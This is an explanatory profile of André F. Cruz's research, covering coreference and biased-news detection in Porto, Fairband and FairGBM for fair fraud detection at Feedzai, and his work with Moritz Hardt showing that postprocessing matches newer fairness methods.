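# André F. Cruz: from fraud detection research at Feedzai to doctoral work with Moritz Hardt in Tübingen

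## Studies in Porto and the ideas his later work uses (2018–2020)

André F. Cruz is a Portuguese computer scientist who works on fairness in machine learning. He studies whether automated decisions go wrong more often for some groups of people than for others, and what trade-offs come with changing that. He finished a master's degree at the University of Porto in 2020, then worked as a researcher at Feedzai, a company that builds fraud detection software, for about two years, according to the biography in Priberam's seminar announcement *FairGBM*. He then moved to Germany for a doctorate at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Tübingen, where Moritz Hardt advises him in the Social Foundations of Computation department. Their first joint paper came out in 2023.

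In January 2025 Cruz began a six-month stay at Harvard University as a visiting scholar, hosted by Rediet Abebe and Sham Kakade. In the latest dated item on his news page, from January 2026, he announced a paper at ICLR, a major machine learning conference. In May 2026 his homepage still described him as a PhD student and didn't mention a finished thesis or a new post.

### Language research

Cruz studied at Porto's engineering faculty, FEUP, in the Integrated Master in Informatics and Computing Engineering, a combined undergraduate and master's programme. In 2017 he won a ten-month scholarship in the first round of a Gulbenkian Foundation programme for students of artificial intelligence. According to FEUP's *MIEIC students selected on the 1st edition of Gulbenkian New Talents*, his project was to improve a coreference resolution model with information about meaning, then test whether this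 helped ArgMine, a system for finding arguments in text. His tutor was Henrique Lopes Cardoso of the faculty's artificial intelligence laboratory. With Lopes Cardoso and Gil Rocha, then a doctoral student, he published five papers on language between 2018 and 2020, several under the name André Ferreira Cruz.

Coreference resolution means working out which words in a text refer to the same thing. In "Ana lent her brother the car and he crashed it", a program has to link "he" to the brother and "it" to the car. Programs learn this from texts in which people have marked the links by hand, and Portuguese has fewer such texts than bigger languages do. In *Exploring Spanish Corpora for Portuguese Coreference Resolution* (2018), Cruz, Rocha and Lopes Cardoso therefore trained models on Spanish and applied them directly to Portuguese. They reported state-of-the-art systems for each language and,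 more cautiously, "promising results" from using the Spanish models on Portuguese. Lopes Cardoso developed a public coreference tool, and PORTULAN CLARIN's *FEUP CoRef* page lists the 2018 paper as the one for users to cite. The three also wrote a survey of the field, *Coreference Resolution* (2020), whose section on common challenges opens with biases and imbalanced datasets.

The group's other subject was slanted news. In 2019 it entered SemEval, a competition in which teams build systems for the same language task and the organisers score them on hidden data. The task was to distinguish hyperpartisan articles, which are extremely biased toward one side, from mainstream ones. The organisers supplied 645 articles that people had labelled individually and another 750,000 labelled according to their publisher. In *Team Fernando-Pessa at SemEval-2019 Task 4*, Cruz, Rocha and colleagues (2019)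 used only the 645 individually labelled articles.

From each article their program computed nine measures of style:

- the number of sentences
- the average sentence length in words
- the average sentence length in characters, and its variance
- the average word length, and its variance
- the frequency of punctuation
- the frequency of capital letters
- the ratio of distinct words to all words

It also used the frequencies of the 50 most common words and word pairs, after dropping words such as "the" that appear everywhere. The team chose not to use neural networks. They argued that any automatic news filter risks censoring by accident, so a person should be able to inspect what the model has learned.

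Their entry was a random forest, a collection of decision trees that vote. It classified 71.7% of the test articles correctly. After the deadline, they reached 72.9% by tuning gradient boosting, which builds small decision trees one after another, each correcting the errors of those before it. The organisers' baseline scored 46.2% and the winning team 82.2%. The test was fairly hard because its articles came from publishers absent from the training data, so no system could score by recognising a newspaper.

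The later gradient boosting model was more accurate than the random forest but wrongly flagged more mainstream articles, which matters for the worry about censorship. The random forest identified 57.0% of the hyperpartisan articles, and 80.6% of the articles it flagged were hyperpartisan. Combined with its accuracy, those figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 14% of the mainstream articles. The same calculation gives about 18% for the gradient boosting model. The paper does not discuss this difference.

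The team could inspect the models to see which measures mattered most, and the number of sentences and the frequency of capital letters ranked highest. Hyperpartisan articles in the labelled data averaged 37.5 sentences, against 20.4 for mainstream ones, and had shorter sentences and a less varied vocabulary. The difference in vocabulary may be partly an artefact, since longer texts repeat more words whatever their politics. The stem "trump" was also in the top ten, and "Hillary" and "Obama" were in the top twenty. Cruz and colleagues recognised that such names would date quickly, but were confident that the model would generalise because it relied mostly on style. They seem a little overconfident, since the forest scored 76.3% in cross-validation, where the team repeatedly held back part of the training articles for checking, but almost five points less on the unfamiliar publishers.

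A side contest gave entrants the answers of all 42 systems. A plain majority vote of these answers was right 88.5% of the time, well above the best single system. The team's random forest, which took the votes as input, got 89.9%.

By November the group had relaxed its rule about neural networks. Ferreira Cruz, Rocha and Lopes Cardoso (2019), in *On Sentence Representations for Propaganda Detection*, compared handcrafted measures with word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers learned from large amounts of text. Their best system fed embeddings into a neural network that reads each sentence in both directions. It came 10th of 25 in a shared contest, with an F1 score of 59.5 out of 100. F1 combines how many of the propaganda sentences a system finds with how many of the sentences it flags are propaganda. Propaganda sentences were the minority in the data, and the team found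 that randomly discarding some of the other sentences before training made the system markedly better at catching them. *On document representations for detection of biased news articles* (2020), which dblp lists on its page *André F. Cruz*, dealt with whole articles again.

### The master's thesis

In his July 2020 thesis, Cruz moved from studying biased text to studying biased models. The thesis started from reports that machine learning systems discriminated when predicting reoffending, screening job applicants and estimating the risk of mortgage default. Many of these systems were also black boxes, meaning that people can see the inputs and outputs but cannot easily inspect how the systems get from one to the other.

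Cruz (2020), *Fairness-Aware Hyperparameter Optimization*, is about choosing a model's hyperparameters for both accuracy and fairness. Hyperparameters are settings that the developer chooses before training, such as the number of trees in a forest. Developers usually try many combinations and keep the one that scores best on a single overall measure, as Cruz and his co-authors had done for the news classifier. But the settings also affect how a model treats different groups, and developers who compare only accuracy will pass over a model that is nearly as accurate and much fairer. Researchers had done comparatively little work on searching for both at once. The thesis examines how to do so efficiently, and how much of one goal developers must give up to improve the other.

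Cruz built a search framework that accepts secondary goals or constraints alongside the main goal. He tried it with several definitions of fairness, then tested it on a fraud detection case study. He had joined Feedzai by October 2020, when he published *A Bandit-Based Algorithm for Fairness-Aware Hyperparameter Optimization* (Cruz, Saleiro and colleagues, 2020), which presents a tuning method that grew out of this work. Carlos Soares of the University of Porto was a co-author.

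### Measuring who bears the errors

Fraud detection shows why a single accuracy figure is not enough. INESC TEC's *How can we measure the fairness of an AI system?* describes the Dutch childcare benefits affair, in which an automated system marked tens of thousands of families as likely fraudsters. The government resigned over this in January 2021. Analyzing such a case precisely requires counting errors separately for each group, and there is more than one way to count them.

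Suppose a bank uses a model to screen applications for new accounts. The model gives each applicant a **risk score** between 0 and 1 that estimates the chance that the application is fraudulent. The bank picks a **decision threshold** of 0.5 and rejects everyone who scores above it. Rejected applicants are called "positives", whether or not they are fraudsters. Group A contains 100 honest applicants and 25 fraudsters, and group B contains 100 honest applicants and 50 fraudsters. The bank rejects 10 of the honest applicants in A and 20 in B.

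| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Honest applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Honest applicants rejected | 10 | 20 |
| Fraudsters | 25 | 50 |
| Fraudsters rejected | 15 | 30 |
| Score of each rejected applicant | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Score of each accepted applicant | 0.1 | 0.2 |

The **false positive rate** (FPR) is the share of honest applicants whom the bank rejects, which is 10% in A and 20% in B. The **true positive rate** (TPR) is the share of fraudsters whom it rejects, which is 60% in both groups (15 of 25, and 30 of 50). **Equalized odds**, also called error rate parity, requires both rates to be the same in every group. The bank fails this test because an honest person in B is twice as likely to be rejected as one in A. It passes a weaker test, equality of opportunity, which here requires only equal TPRs and was one of the definitions Cruz tried in his thesis. Whether the weaker test is the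 right one depends on which error does the harm. In account opening, the harm falls on honest applicants who are rejected, and equal TPRs don't limit how often that happens in either group.

The bank chose the threshold of 0.5, and a different threshold would give different rates. If the bank raises the threshold above 0.6, it rejects nobody and both rates are zero. If it lowers the threshold below every score, it rejects everybody and both rates are 100%. The **ROC curve** plots TPR against FPR as the threshold changes. For group A, it runs from the origin through the point with FPR 10% and TPR 60% to the corner where both are 100%. For group B, the middle point is further right, at FPR 20% and TPR 60%. The bank can reach the points on the straight lines in between by choosing at random which applicants with the same score to reject. If it rejects a random half of the B applicants who score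 0.6, B's FPR falls to 10%, the same as A's, but its TPR falls to 30%.

Equalized odds requires both groups to be at the same point, and the bank can only reach points on or below each group's curve. B's curve runs below A's everywhere between the two ends, so A has to move down to a point that B can reach. The bank could leave B unchanged and reject some members of A at random until A also has an FPR of 20% and a TPR of 60%. This would satisfy equalized odds exactly, but it would turn away ten more honest people without catching any more fraudsters, which is a long-standing objection to treating equal error rates as an end in itself. A better model for group B would raise B's curve instead, though that may need data the bank does not have.

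The area under the ROC curve, or **AUC**, is the chance that a randomly chosen fraudster scores above a randomly chosen honest applicant, with ties counting as half. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Here the AUC is 0.75 for A and 0.70 for B. The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every score would leave it unchanged, even though the scores would then be badly wrong as estimates of risk.

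A score is **calibrated** if, among the cases with score *r*, a fraction *r* turn out positive. The bank's model is calibrated in both groups, even though its FPR in B is double that in A. In A, 15 of the 25 applicants who score 0.6 (60%) are fraudsters, as are 10 of the 100 who score 0.1. In B, 30 of the 50 who score 0.6 are fraudsters, as are 20 of the 100 who score 0.2.

The reason is arithmetic. The number of honest people whom the bank rejects equals the number of fraudsters it rejects, times the ratio of honest people to fraudsters among the rejected. Dividing by the number of honest applicants gives

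FPR = TPR × (fraudsters ÷ honest applicants) × (honest rejected ÷ fraudsters rejected).

For A this is 0.6 × 25/100 × 10/15 = 0.10, and for B it is 0.6 × 50/100 × 20/30 = 0.20. The first and last factors are the same in both groups, so the whole gap in FPR comes from the middle factor, which is larger in B because fraud is more common there.

People can therefore agree on every number in this example and still disagree about whether the bank is fair. A defender of the model can point out that each rejected applicant had a 60% chance of being a fraudster, whichever group they came from. An honest applicant from B can reply that the bank was twice as likely to reject them as an honest applicant from A, because of what other people in their group had done.

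## Fair machine learning for fraud detection at Feedzai (2020–2023)

Pedro Bizarro, co-founder and chief science officer of Feedzai, leads its research department, according to Feedzai's *Pedro Bizarro*. In 2019 Pedro Saleiro joined to lead a new group on fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics. He had earned his doctorate at FEUP and then worked at the University of Chicago on Aequitas, an open-source toolkit for detecting bias in models, according to PyCon DE's *Pedro Saleiro*. Cruz was a research scientist in the company's responsible AI group and writes on his homepage that he "researched and productized fair ML in real-world settings".

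Most of his work there concerned online applications for bank accounts that come with a line of credit. Fraudsters apply under a stolen or invented identity, use up the credit and disappear, leaving the bank with the loss. Honest applicants who are wrongly flagged as fraudsters are denied an account. Feedzai's researchers had more than 500,000 applications made to a large European bank over eight months, of which about 1% were fraudulent.

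Older people were especially exposed to false suspicion, because fraud was about twice as common among applicants who gave their age as over 50. Jesus, Pombal and colleagues (2022) suggest in *Turning the Tables* that fraudsters pretend to be older because banks offer older customers more credit. If so, honest older people come under suspicion because fraudsters lie about their age.

Accuracy isn't a useful measure when fraud is this rare, because a model that approves everyone is right 99% of the time. The bank required a false positive rate (FPR), the share of honest applicants rejected, of at most 5%, and the researchers measured how much fraud a model caught at that limit. To measure fairness, they divided the lower group FPR by the higher one. A score of 100% means the rates are equal, and 50% means honest people in one group are twice as likely to be rejected as those in the other.

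The 5% limit is looser than it sounds. If 1,000 of 100,000 applicants are fraudsters, it lets the bank reject up to 4,950 honest people. At that limit, a model that catches 68% of the fraud stops 680 fraudsters, and the bank rejects about seven honest people for each fraudster it stops.

### Fairband: searching for fairer settings

Cruz's first method at Feedzai, Fairband, grew out of his thesis on hyperparameters. Training a full model for every combination of settings takes a lot of computation, so Fairband builds on Hyperband, an existing method that trains many candidates on a little data, drops most of them and trains the rest on more data.

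In the version that Cruz and colleagues tested in their 2020 preprint, the first pass draws 81 random combinations and trains each on 1.2% of the data. It then trains the best 27 on 3.7% of the data, the best nine on 11%, the best three on 33% and the best one on all of it. A combination that does badly on a small sample might have done well on the full data, so Hyperband makes further passes that start with fewer combinations and more data. The last pass trains five combinations on all the data from the start. A complete run tries 143 combinations.

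Fairband differs in how it ranks the candidates:

score = α × performance + (1 − α) × fairness

With α at 1, this is ordinary Hyperband. Developers can fix α themselves or let the program reset it before each cut, using

α = 0.5 + 0.5 × (average fairness − average performance).

If the current candidates average 60% on performance and 40% on fairness, α is 0.4, so fairness gets the larger weight.

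Because the ranking uses only a model's results, Fairband works with any type of model and any measure of fairness. But it doesn't change how a model learns, so it can find a fair model only if some combination of settings produces one. Cruz and colleagues found that such combinations exist. On Adult, a dataset from the 1994 US census, one model was 44.8% fairer than the most accurate model and only 0.8% less accurate.

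They tried Fairband on the bank's data and three public datasets: Adult, COMPAS (on reoffending) and Donors Choose (on school projects at risk of missing their funding targets). Every search method had the same training budget. The table gives averages over 15 runs on test data, with Fairband setting α automatically.

| Dataset | Performance, Hyperband | Performance, Fairband | Fairness, Hyperband | Fairness, Fairband |
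|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank account fraud | 69.0% | 62.6% | 43.9% | 74.9% |
| Adult | 99.4% | 90.1% | 53.3% | 93.9% |
| COMPAS | 82.6% | 79.2% | 24.1% | 41.6% |
| Donors Choose | 53.4% | 50.0% | 34.7% | 87.3% |

Performance on the bank data is the share of fraud caught. On COMPAS, Adult and Donors Choose, it is precision, the share of flagged cases that were positive. Fairness is measured by comparing groups' false positive rates on the bank data and COMPAS, where being flagged harms people, and their true positive rates on Adult and Donors Choose, where being flagged helps them.

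On the COMPAS dataset, the models Fairband chose scored 97% on fairness on the validation data used to pick them, but only 41.6% on new data. Cruz and colleagues attribute the drop to the small dataset and a strict 2% limit on false positives, which together leave few errors to compare.

Much of the gain on the bank data came from considering fairness when picking the final model. Random search reached 40.4% when it ignored fairness. When the researchers ran it again and considered fairness only at that last step, it reached 66.6%, about three quarters of the way to Fairband's 74.9%, and caught slightly more fraud than Fairband.

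The later version of the study, *Promoting Fairness through Hyperparameter Optimization* (Cruz, Saleiro and colleagues, 2021), reported a larger figure, a 111% gain in fairness for a 6% loss of performance, compared with a search that ignored fairness. Both percentages are relative changes on the bank data alone, averaged over 15 runs. The ratio of false positive rates rose from 35.2% to 74.2%, while the share of fraud caught fell from 68.4% to 64.0%.

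Suppose that a fifth of the honest people among the same 100,000 applicants are over 50, and that this group has the higher FPR. The change would lower the older group's FPR from about 10.4% to 6.3% and raise the younger group's from about 3.7% to 4.7%. The bank would reject about 800 fewer honest older people and about 800 more honest younger people. It would still reject 5% of honest applicants overall, so the gain in fairness comes mostly from redistributing false alarms. It would also let in 44 more fraudsters.

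### FairGBM: fairness during training

Unlike Fairband, which chooses among models that were not trained to be fair, FairGBM makes fairness part of training. Cruz, Belém and colleagues built it on LightGBM, a widely used gradient boosting program, and described it in *FairGBM* (2022). They presented it at ICLR in 2023, after Cruz had moved to Tübingen.

In each round of boosting, the program works out whether a slightly higher or lower score for each training case would reduce the model's error, then fits a small tree that moves the scores in those directions. This requires the slope of the error, which is how much the error changes when a score changes slightly.

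The FPR changes only when a score crosses the decision threshold, and then it jumps. If the threshold is 0.5, for example, lowering an honest applicant's score from 0.70 to 0.69 leaves the FPR unchanged. The slope of the FPR is therefore zero almost everywhere and undefined at the jumps, so the program can't use it to find how to lower the FPR.

FairGBM therefore uses a smooth substitute. An honest applicant normally adds either 0 or 1 to the count of false positives, but in the substitute they add log(1 + eᶠ), where *f* is the log-odds, a rescaled risk score that equals zero when the risk score is 0.5. The slope of this curve is the risk score, so an honest applicant who scores 0.7 gets a downward push of 0.7, while one who scores 0.1 gets a push of 0.1. For missed fraud, the formula is the same with the sign of *f* reversed.

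The substitute is imperfect, since two groups can have the same smooth average while different shares of their members score above the threshold. FairGBM deals with this by using the smooth version to build trees and the real counts to decide how much fairness should matter. With two groups, each new tree tries to reduce

ordinary error + λ × (smooth FPR of the worse-treated group − smooth FPR of the other group).

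The weight λ starts at zero, so the first tree is an ordinary one. After each tree, the program measures the real gap and updates the weight:

new λ = old λ + step size × (real FPR of the worse-treated group − real FPR of the other group).

If the two groups' rates are 20% and 10% and the step size is 1, λ rises by 0.1, and it keeps rising for as long as the gap remains. A higher λ more strongly lowers the scores of honest people in the worse-treated group and raises those of honest people in the other. Cruz and colleagues took this approach from Andrew Cotter and colleagues, whose method was available for neural networks but not for boosted trees.

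The theory behind the method guarantees an approximately fair and accurate result only for a randomised version, which uses a random number of the trees for each prediction. This adds almost no overhead, since a model with 500 trees already contains all the models with fewer trees. But the same applicant could be accepted on one attempt and rejected on the next. Always using every tree avoids this inconsistency and gave similar results in the experiments, but it lacks the guarantee.

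Another problem for banks is that FairGBM equalises error rates at a threshold of 0.5, and moving the threshold afterwards may undo the balance. The researchers therefore made the bank's 5% limit a second constraint during training, which shifts the scores until 0.5 is the right threshold. The shifted scores may no longer be calibrated.

Cruz and colleagues compared FairGBM with ordinary LightGBM and with methods from Fairlearn, an open-source package. Two of the Fairlearn methods were exponentiated gradient, which picks one of several models at random for each prediction, and grid search, which keeps the single model with the best trade-off between performance and fairness. The team trained 100 models per method and chose among them by weighting performance at 0.75 and fairness at 0.25. On the census data, the models predicted whether someone earns over $50,000, and a model counted as fair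 if it missed high earners equally often among men and women.

| Method | Census fairness | Census accuracy | Census training time | Bank fairness | Fraud caught | Bank training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairGBM | 99.3% | 81.7% | 9.9 h | 87.5% | 65.9% | 3.5 h |
| LightGBM | 74.6% | 81.1% | 4.6 h | 66.6% | 61.1% | 1.4 h |
| Exponentiated gradient | 93.8% | 81.6% | 99.4 h | not tested | not tested | not tested |
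| Grid search | 65.8% | 81.8% | 43.8 h | 98.4% | 23.7% | 21.4 h |

FairGBM took about twice as long to train as LightGBM, but a tenth as long as exponentiated gradient, its closest competitor on the census data. The researchers left exponentiated gradient out of the bank test because it gives only yes-or-no answers, and they needed scores to meet the 5% limit. On four more census tasks, FairGBM had the best trade-off on one and tied for the best on three.

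FairGBM caught more fraud than LightGBM, which has no fairness constraint, because of how the models were selected. Fairness counted for a quarter of the score, which favoured LightGBM models that caught less fraud but happened to be fairer. When the researchers put 95% of the weight on performance, LightGBM caught 67.3% of the fraud at 36.0% fairness, and FairGBM caught 66.6% at 80.2%. This comparison is a better guide to how much the constraint reduces fraud detection, and the reduction is only 0.7 points. In the 2021 study, Fairband lost 4.4 points to reach a slightly lower level of fairness, although the two experiments weren't set up identically.

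Feedzai's own researchers produced the bank results using one bank's private data, with a single month held back for the final test. Outsiders can't rerun those experiments, but they can rerun the census ones, whose code and data are public. More seriously, the comparison left out postprocessing, which sets a different threshold for each group after training. Cruz and colleagues objected that the method requires knowing an applicant's group at the time of the decision and can give poor results. Cruz later tested it against FairGBM in Tübingen.

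### Where the unfairness comes from

Both methods are meant to shrink the gap between groups, whatever its cause. In *Understanding Unfairness in Fraud Detection through Model and Data Bias Interactions* (2022), Pombal, Cruz and colleagues looked for causes by adding artificial columns to the bank's data. One column assigned each applicant to an invented group, A or B, so the researchers knew exactly what bias they had put in. They trained six types of model on ten versions of each dataset.

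When group membership was random, the models treated groups A and B equally on average, even if one was tiny. But the results for a tiny group varied a lot from one version to the next, so a model could be quite unfair by chance.

When group A had more fraud than group B, the model was more likely to wrongly flag honest people in A and also more likely to catch fraudsters there. Either hiding the group column from the model or equalising the groups' fraud rates in the training data was enough to balance the error rates.

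Neither remedy worked when the two groups had equal fraud rates but fraud was harder to recognise in group A. Both error rates were higher for group A, and hiding the group column widened the gap in false alarms. Random forests, the fairest type of model when the groups differed only in their fraud rates, became the least fair. Developers therefore need to know what kind of bias their data has before they choose a remedy, but this is difficult to identify outside an experiment.

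Hiding the group probably also works better with an invented group than a real one, because real data contain other clues to which group someone belongs to. In *Evaluating Fairness in Transaction Fraud Models*, Kamalaruban (2024) removed attributes such as gender from synthetic payment data at Featurespace, another fraud detection company. This did not reduce the bias, probably because other columns were correlated with the removed ones.

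Jesus and colleagues, including Cruz, tried to give outsiders something closer to the bank's data. They published six synthetic datasets, each with a million applications and 30 columns. To make them, the researchers added random noise to the real records, grouped ages and incomes into bands, and used the result to train a generative adversarial network, in which one part produces fake records and another is trained to distinguish them from the originals. One dataset imitates the bank's data, and the other five have different group sizes, fraud rates or patterns of fraud. In two of them, the bias changes between the six training months and the two test months, as it might when fraudsters adapt.

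The researchers then trained 100 ordinary LightGBM models on each dataset. On the dataset that imitates the bank's data, the models that caught the most fraud had a fairness score of about 30%, so honest people over 50 were more than three times as likely as younger ones to be flagged. These models were often not the best on the datasets where the bias changes.

Other researchers can use the datasets to compare methods, but not to confirm Feedzai's results on the original records. Jesus and colleagues also warn against using models trained on the datasets to detect real fraud. The added noise partly protects applicants' privacy. The team tried generators with stronger privacy guarantees but found their output too poor to be useful.

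Cruz also co-authored *TimeSHAP* (Bento, Saleiro and colleagues, 2020), a tool for explaining predictions based on sequences of events, such as a customer's logins and payments. It replaces events or features with average values and measures how the model's score changes. In a model that detects stolen accounts, this showed that age had a suspiciously strong influence, and an audit then confirmed that older clients got more false alarms. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Techniques for Irregular Temporal Classification of Multidrug Resistance Acquisition* (2024) later adapted the tool to predictions about intensive care patients.

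### Products and patents

Feedzai (2021) announced Fairband in March 2021 and said customers would get it in the second quarter. In the press release, it advertised a 93% average increase in fairness with a "near-zero sacrifice" in accuracy. The 93% matches the average relative gain over the four datasets in the 2020 preprint, where the average loss of performance was 7.3%. On the bank data alone, the gain was 71% and the loss was 9.3%, which seems too large to call near zero. Cruz says he "productized" fair machine learning, which suggests that some of the work reached products, but neither he nor the press release names a bank that used it.

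Feedzai also applied for a patent on the method. *Bandit-Based Techniques for Fairness-Aware Hyperparameter Optimization* (Soares, Bizarro and colleagues, 2022) lists Cruz and Saleiro as fellow inventors. The US application was still pending in April 2026, after almost five years, according to Prosecution Insights' page of the same title. The examiner questioned whether this type of invention can be patented and whether it was too obvious. Feedzai holds a US patent from August 2023 on generating datasets with a chosen bias, with Jesus as the first-named inventor, according to Trea's *Pedro dos Santos Saleiro*.

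FairGBM's code has been public since September 2022, but Feedzai released it only for non-commercial use, so a bank can't simply download and use it. Bizarro still promotes the approach, and in *Responsible AI & The TRUST Framework* (2025) he presented fairness and performance as compatible. FairGBM's results on the bank data mostly support him, with a performance loss of under one percentage point. Fairband's loss was several points, and Jesus and colleagues estimate that a drop of that size often means millions in fraud losses.

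## Testing seven years of fairness methods in Tübingen (2023–2024)

Cruz had reached Tübingen by March 2023, when the final version of *FairGBM* listed both Feedzai and the Max Planck Institute as his affiliations. His roughly two years at Feedzai suggest that he moved in late 2022 or early 2023. The International Max Planck Research School for Intelligent Systems, a doctoral school, supports his studies. In October 2026 Hardt still listed him as a PhD student.

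Moritz Hardt joined the institute from the University of California, Berkeley, part-time in July 2021 and full-time in January 2022. He had written his Princeton dissertation on privacy and fairness in classifying sensitive data, then worked at IBM Research and Google. According to idw's *Social perspective on computer science at the center of research*, he founded the Social Foundations of Computation department to treat computer science "from the ground up as a social science". He thought the field too often regarded social problems as side effects of technology rather than studying them in their own right.

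Hardt was also a co-inventor of postprocessing, the method missing from FairGBM's experiments.

### The 2016 method

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed equalized odds as a test for machine learning models and showed how to pass it without retraining anything. Postprocessing starts from the risk scores of a finished model and sets a decision threshold for each group:

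1. Draw each group's ROC curve. All the points that a developer can reach with thresholds and random choices form the group's ROC hull.
2. Find the area where the groups' hulls overlap, and pick the point in it with the lowest expected cost of errors.
3. For each group, find the threshold, or the random mix of two thresholds, that gives this point.

A bank using a mix of two thresholds would reject every applicant above the higher one, accept every applicant below the lower one, and decide the cases in between by a weighted coin toss.

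Hardt and colleagues also proved that the method is close to optimal if the scores are good enough. The ideal score is the true probability of the outcome given everything the model can know about a person. Postprocessing the ideal score gives the best possible classifier that satisfies equalized odds, so no method that builds fairness into training can beat it. For a real model, they showed that

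expected loss ≤ loss of the best fair classifier + 2√2 × d.

For the positive and negative cases in each group, the share scoring above a given threshold can differ between the model's scores and the ideal ones. *d* is the largest such difference at any threshold. If *d* is one percentage point and each error has a loss of 1, postprocessing makes at most about 2.8 more errors per 100 decisions than the best fair classifier.

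A year later, *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors* (Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2017), which Srebro co-authored, showed how the method can fail. Its example is a population in which group membership predicts the outcome slightly better than the only other clue does. Suppose that half the people are fraudsters, and that group membership predicts fraud correctly 95% of the time and the other clue 90%. A model that gives only yes-or-no answers will make the fewest errors by flagging everyone in one group and nobody in the other. Postprocessing can't repair this model, because its output is the same for everyone in a group. The only way to equalise the error rates is to ignore the model, which means being wrong half the time. A model that used only the other clue would satisfy equalized odds and be wrong 10% of the time.

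The failure disappears if the model gives accurate probabilities. In the high-risk group, people with the suspicious clue would score about 99% and those without it 68%. In the low-risk group, the scores would be 32% and 1%. Thresholds of 80% for the first group and 20% for the second would flag exactly the people with the clue and bring the error rate back to 10%. But Woodworth and colleagues pointed out that nobody can learn ideal probabilities from limited data. They also showed that a model restricted to very few features can fail in the same way even when it gives probabilities. They concluded that developers need to account for fairness during training.

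Many researchers agreed, and hundreds of papers offered improvements on postprocessing. In *Can Fairness be Automated?*, Weerts, Pfisterer and colleagues (2024) observed that developers still had little guidance on which method to choose.

### Two errors in earlier comparisons

Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, tested whether the newer methods were better. They gave an oral presentation of the results at ICLR in Vienna in May 2024, which Cruz describes on his homepage as "notable top 5%". They argued that two errors had made earlier comparisons unfair to postprocessing.

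The first error was to compare methods at different levels of fairness. Cruz and Hardt measure unfairness by the largest difference in FPR or TPR between any two groups (the "gap"). Researchers usually used postprocessing to close the gap completely, while the rival methods left some of it open. Closing the last few points can lower accuracy considerably. In an example from Cruz and Hardt's ICLR slides, a model was 80.1% accurate with a gap of 44 percentage points. Postprocessing it to a gap of five points lowered its accuracy to 79.9%, and closing the gap entirely lowered it to 77.6%. A rival method with 79% accuracy and a five-point gap would look better than postprocessing at 77.6%, even though postprocessing reaches 79.9% at the same gap.

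Popular software packages had no efficient way to postprocess to a chosen gap, so Cruz and Hardt wrote one. For every pair of groups *a* and *b*, it requires

|FPR of *a* − FPR of *b*| ≤ r and |TPR of *a* − TPR of *b*| ≤ r.

Setting *r* to 0 gives equalized odds, and setting it to 1 removes the constraint. The groups no longer have to share one point, so the program picks a separate point inside each group's ROC hull. It chooses the points that minimise

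The expected cost of a classifier's errors is (cost of a false positive × share of negatives × overall FPR) + (cost of a false negative × share of positives × (1 − overall TPR)).

The overall FPR is the average of the groups' FPRs, weighted by how many negative cases each group has. The overall TPR is the average of their TPRs, weighted by positive cases. Because the hulls have straight edges and all the formulas are linear, this is a linear program, which standard software solves in seconds.

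With one threshold for everybody, the invented bank from the first section made 60 errors on 275 applicants, and its FPR was 10% in group A and 20% in group B. If both kinds of error count equally, the best solution with exactly equal rates makes 70 errors. When the constraint is relaxed to *r* = 0.05, the linear program finds a solution with 64. Group A then has an FPR of 13.9% and a TPR of 61.7%, and group B has 18.9% and 56.7%.

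The second error was to compare methods built on different underlying models. If a fairness method that uses gradient boosting beats a postprocessed logistic regression, the boosting may be the reason. Cruz and Hardt's solution was **unprocessing**, which shows how good a fairness-trained model's scores are by keeping them and resetting the group thresholds to make as few errors as possible, ignoring fairness.

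Take two invented models, Plain and Fair. Only Fair had a fairness constraint in training.

| Invented example | Plain: accuracy | Plain: gap | Fair: accuracy | Fair: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As trained | 82% | 30 points | 79% | 5 points |
| Unprocessed | 82% | 30 points | 80% | 28 points |
| Postprocessed to a 5-point gap | 81% | 5 points | 79% | 5 points |

As trained, neither model is better on both measures. After unprocessing, Plain gets 82% right without a constraint and Fair only 80%, so Plain has the better scores. Cruz and Hardt hypothesized that the model that is more accurate in this comparison is also more accurate at every smaller gap, as Plain is in the last row. If Fair had reached 84% after unprocessing, its training would have produced the better scores, and a developer should postprocess those instead.

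Plain doesn't change when unprocessed because its scores are calibrated in each group, as ordinary training tends to make them. Cruz and Hardt prove that the best threshold is then the same for every group:

threshold = cost of a false positive ÷ (cost of a false positive + cost of a false negative).

If both errors cost the same, this is 0.5. If a false alarm costs four times as much as a miss, it is 0.8.

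### Eleven thousand models

Cruz and Hardt used five prediction tasks from the 2018 American Community Survey: income, employment, commuting time, health insurance coverage and changes of address. Each task covered between 0.6 and 2.3 million people. A sixth dataset, on the use of medical services, covered about 49,000. The researchers grouped people by race and ran each census task twice, once with the four largest groups and once with only the two largest. The medical dataset brought the total to 11 scenarios.

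Cruz and Hardt started with four ordinary types of model: gradient boosting, random forests, neural networks and logistic regression. They combined these with two preprocessing methods and three inprocessing methods (exponentiated gradient, grid search and Cruz's FairGBM). Not every combination is possible, so the total came to 20, including the four ordinary models on their own. For each of the 20, they trained 50 models with random hyperparameters, which made 1,000 models per scenario and 11,000 in all. The computing would take one 64-core machine about two weeks.

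In each scenario, they unprocessed all 1,000 models on validation data and picked the most accurate one. They then postprocessed its scores to a range of gaps, in steps of one percentage point, and compared the results with the original 1,000 models on separate test data. Postprocessing matched or beat every rival at every gap, within 95% confidence intervals. The intervals were wide on the medical data, so a match there is weaker evidence.

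FairGBM and exponentiated gradient had the best trade-offs of the five fairness methods, and FairGBM was again much faster. But postprocessing did at least as well as both. At least on census data, the results weakened the case Cruz and his Feedzai colleagues had made for enforcing fairness during training. None of the scenarios resembled bank fraud, where positives are rare and the bank limits false alarms to 5%, so FairGBM might still have an advantage there.

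Unexpectedly, the most accurate scores in three of the five census tasks with four groups came from a model trained with a fairness method. Two of these models used a preprocessing method that removes correlations between group membership and the other columns, and the third used grid search. Cruz and Hardt suggest that fairness methods may benefit from using more computation. This is plausible for grid search, but the preprocessing method added relatively little training time. Luck may also have played a part, since many of the top models were about equally accurate. Models trained for fairness are still worth considering for developers who want the best scores to postprocess.

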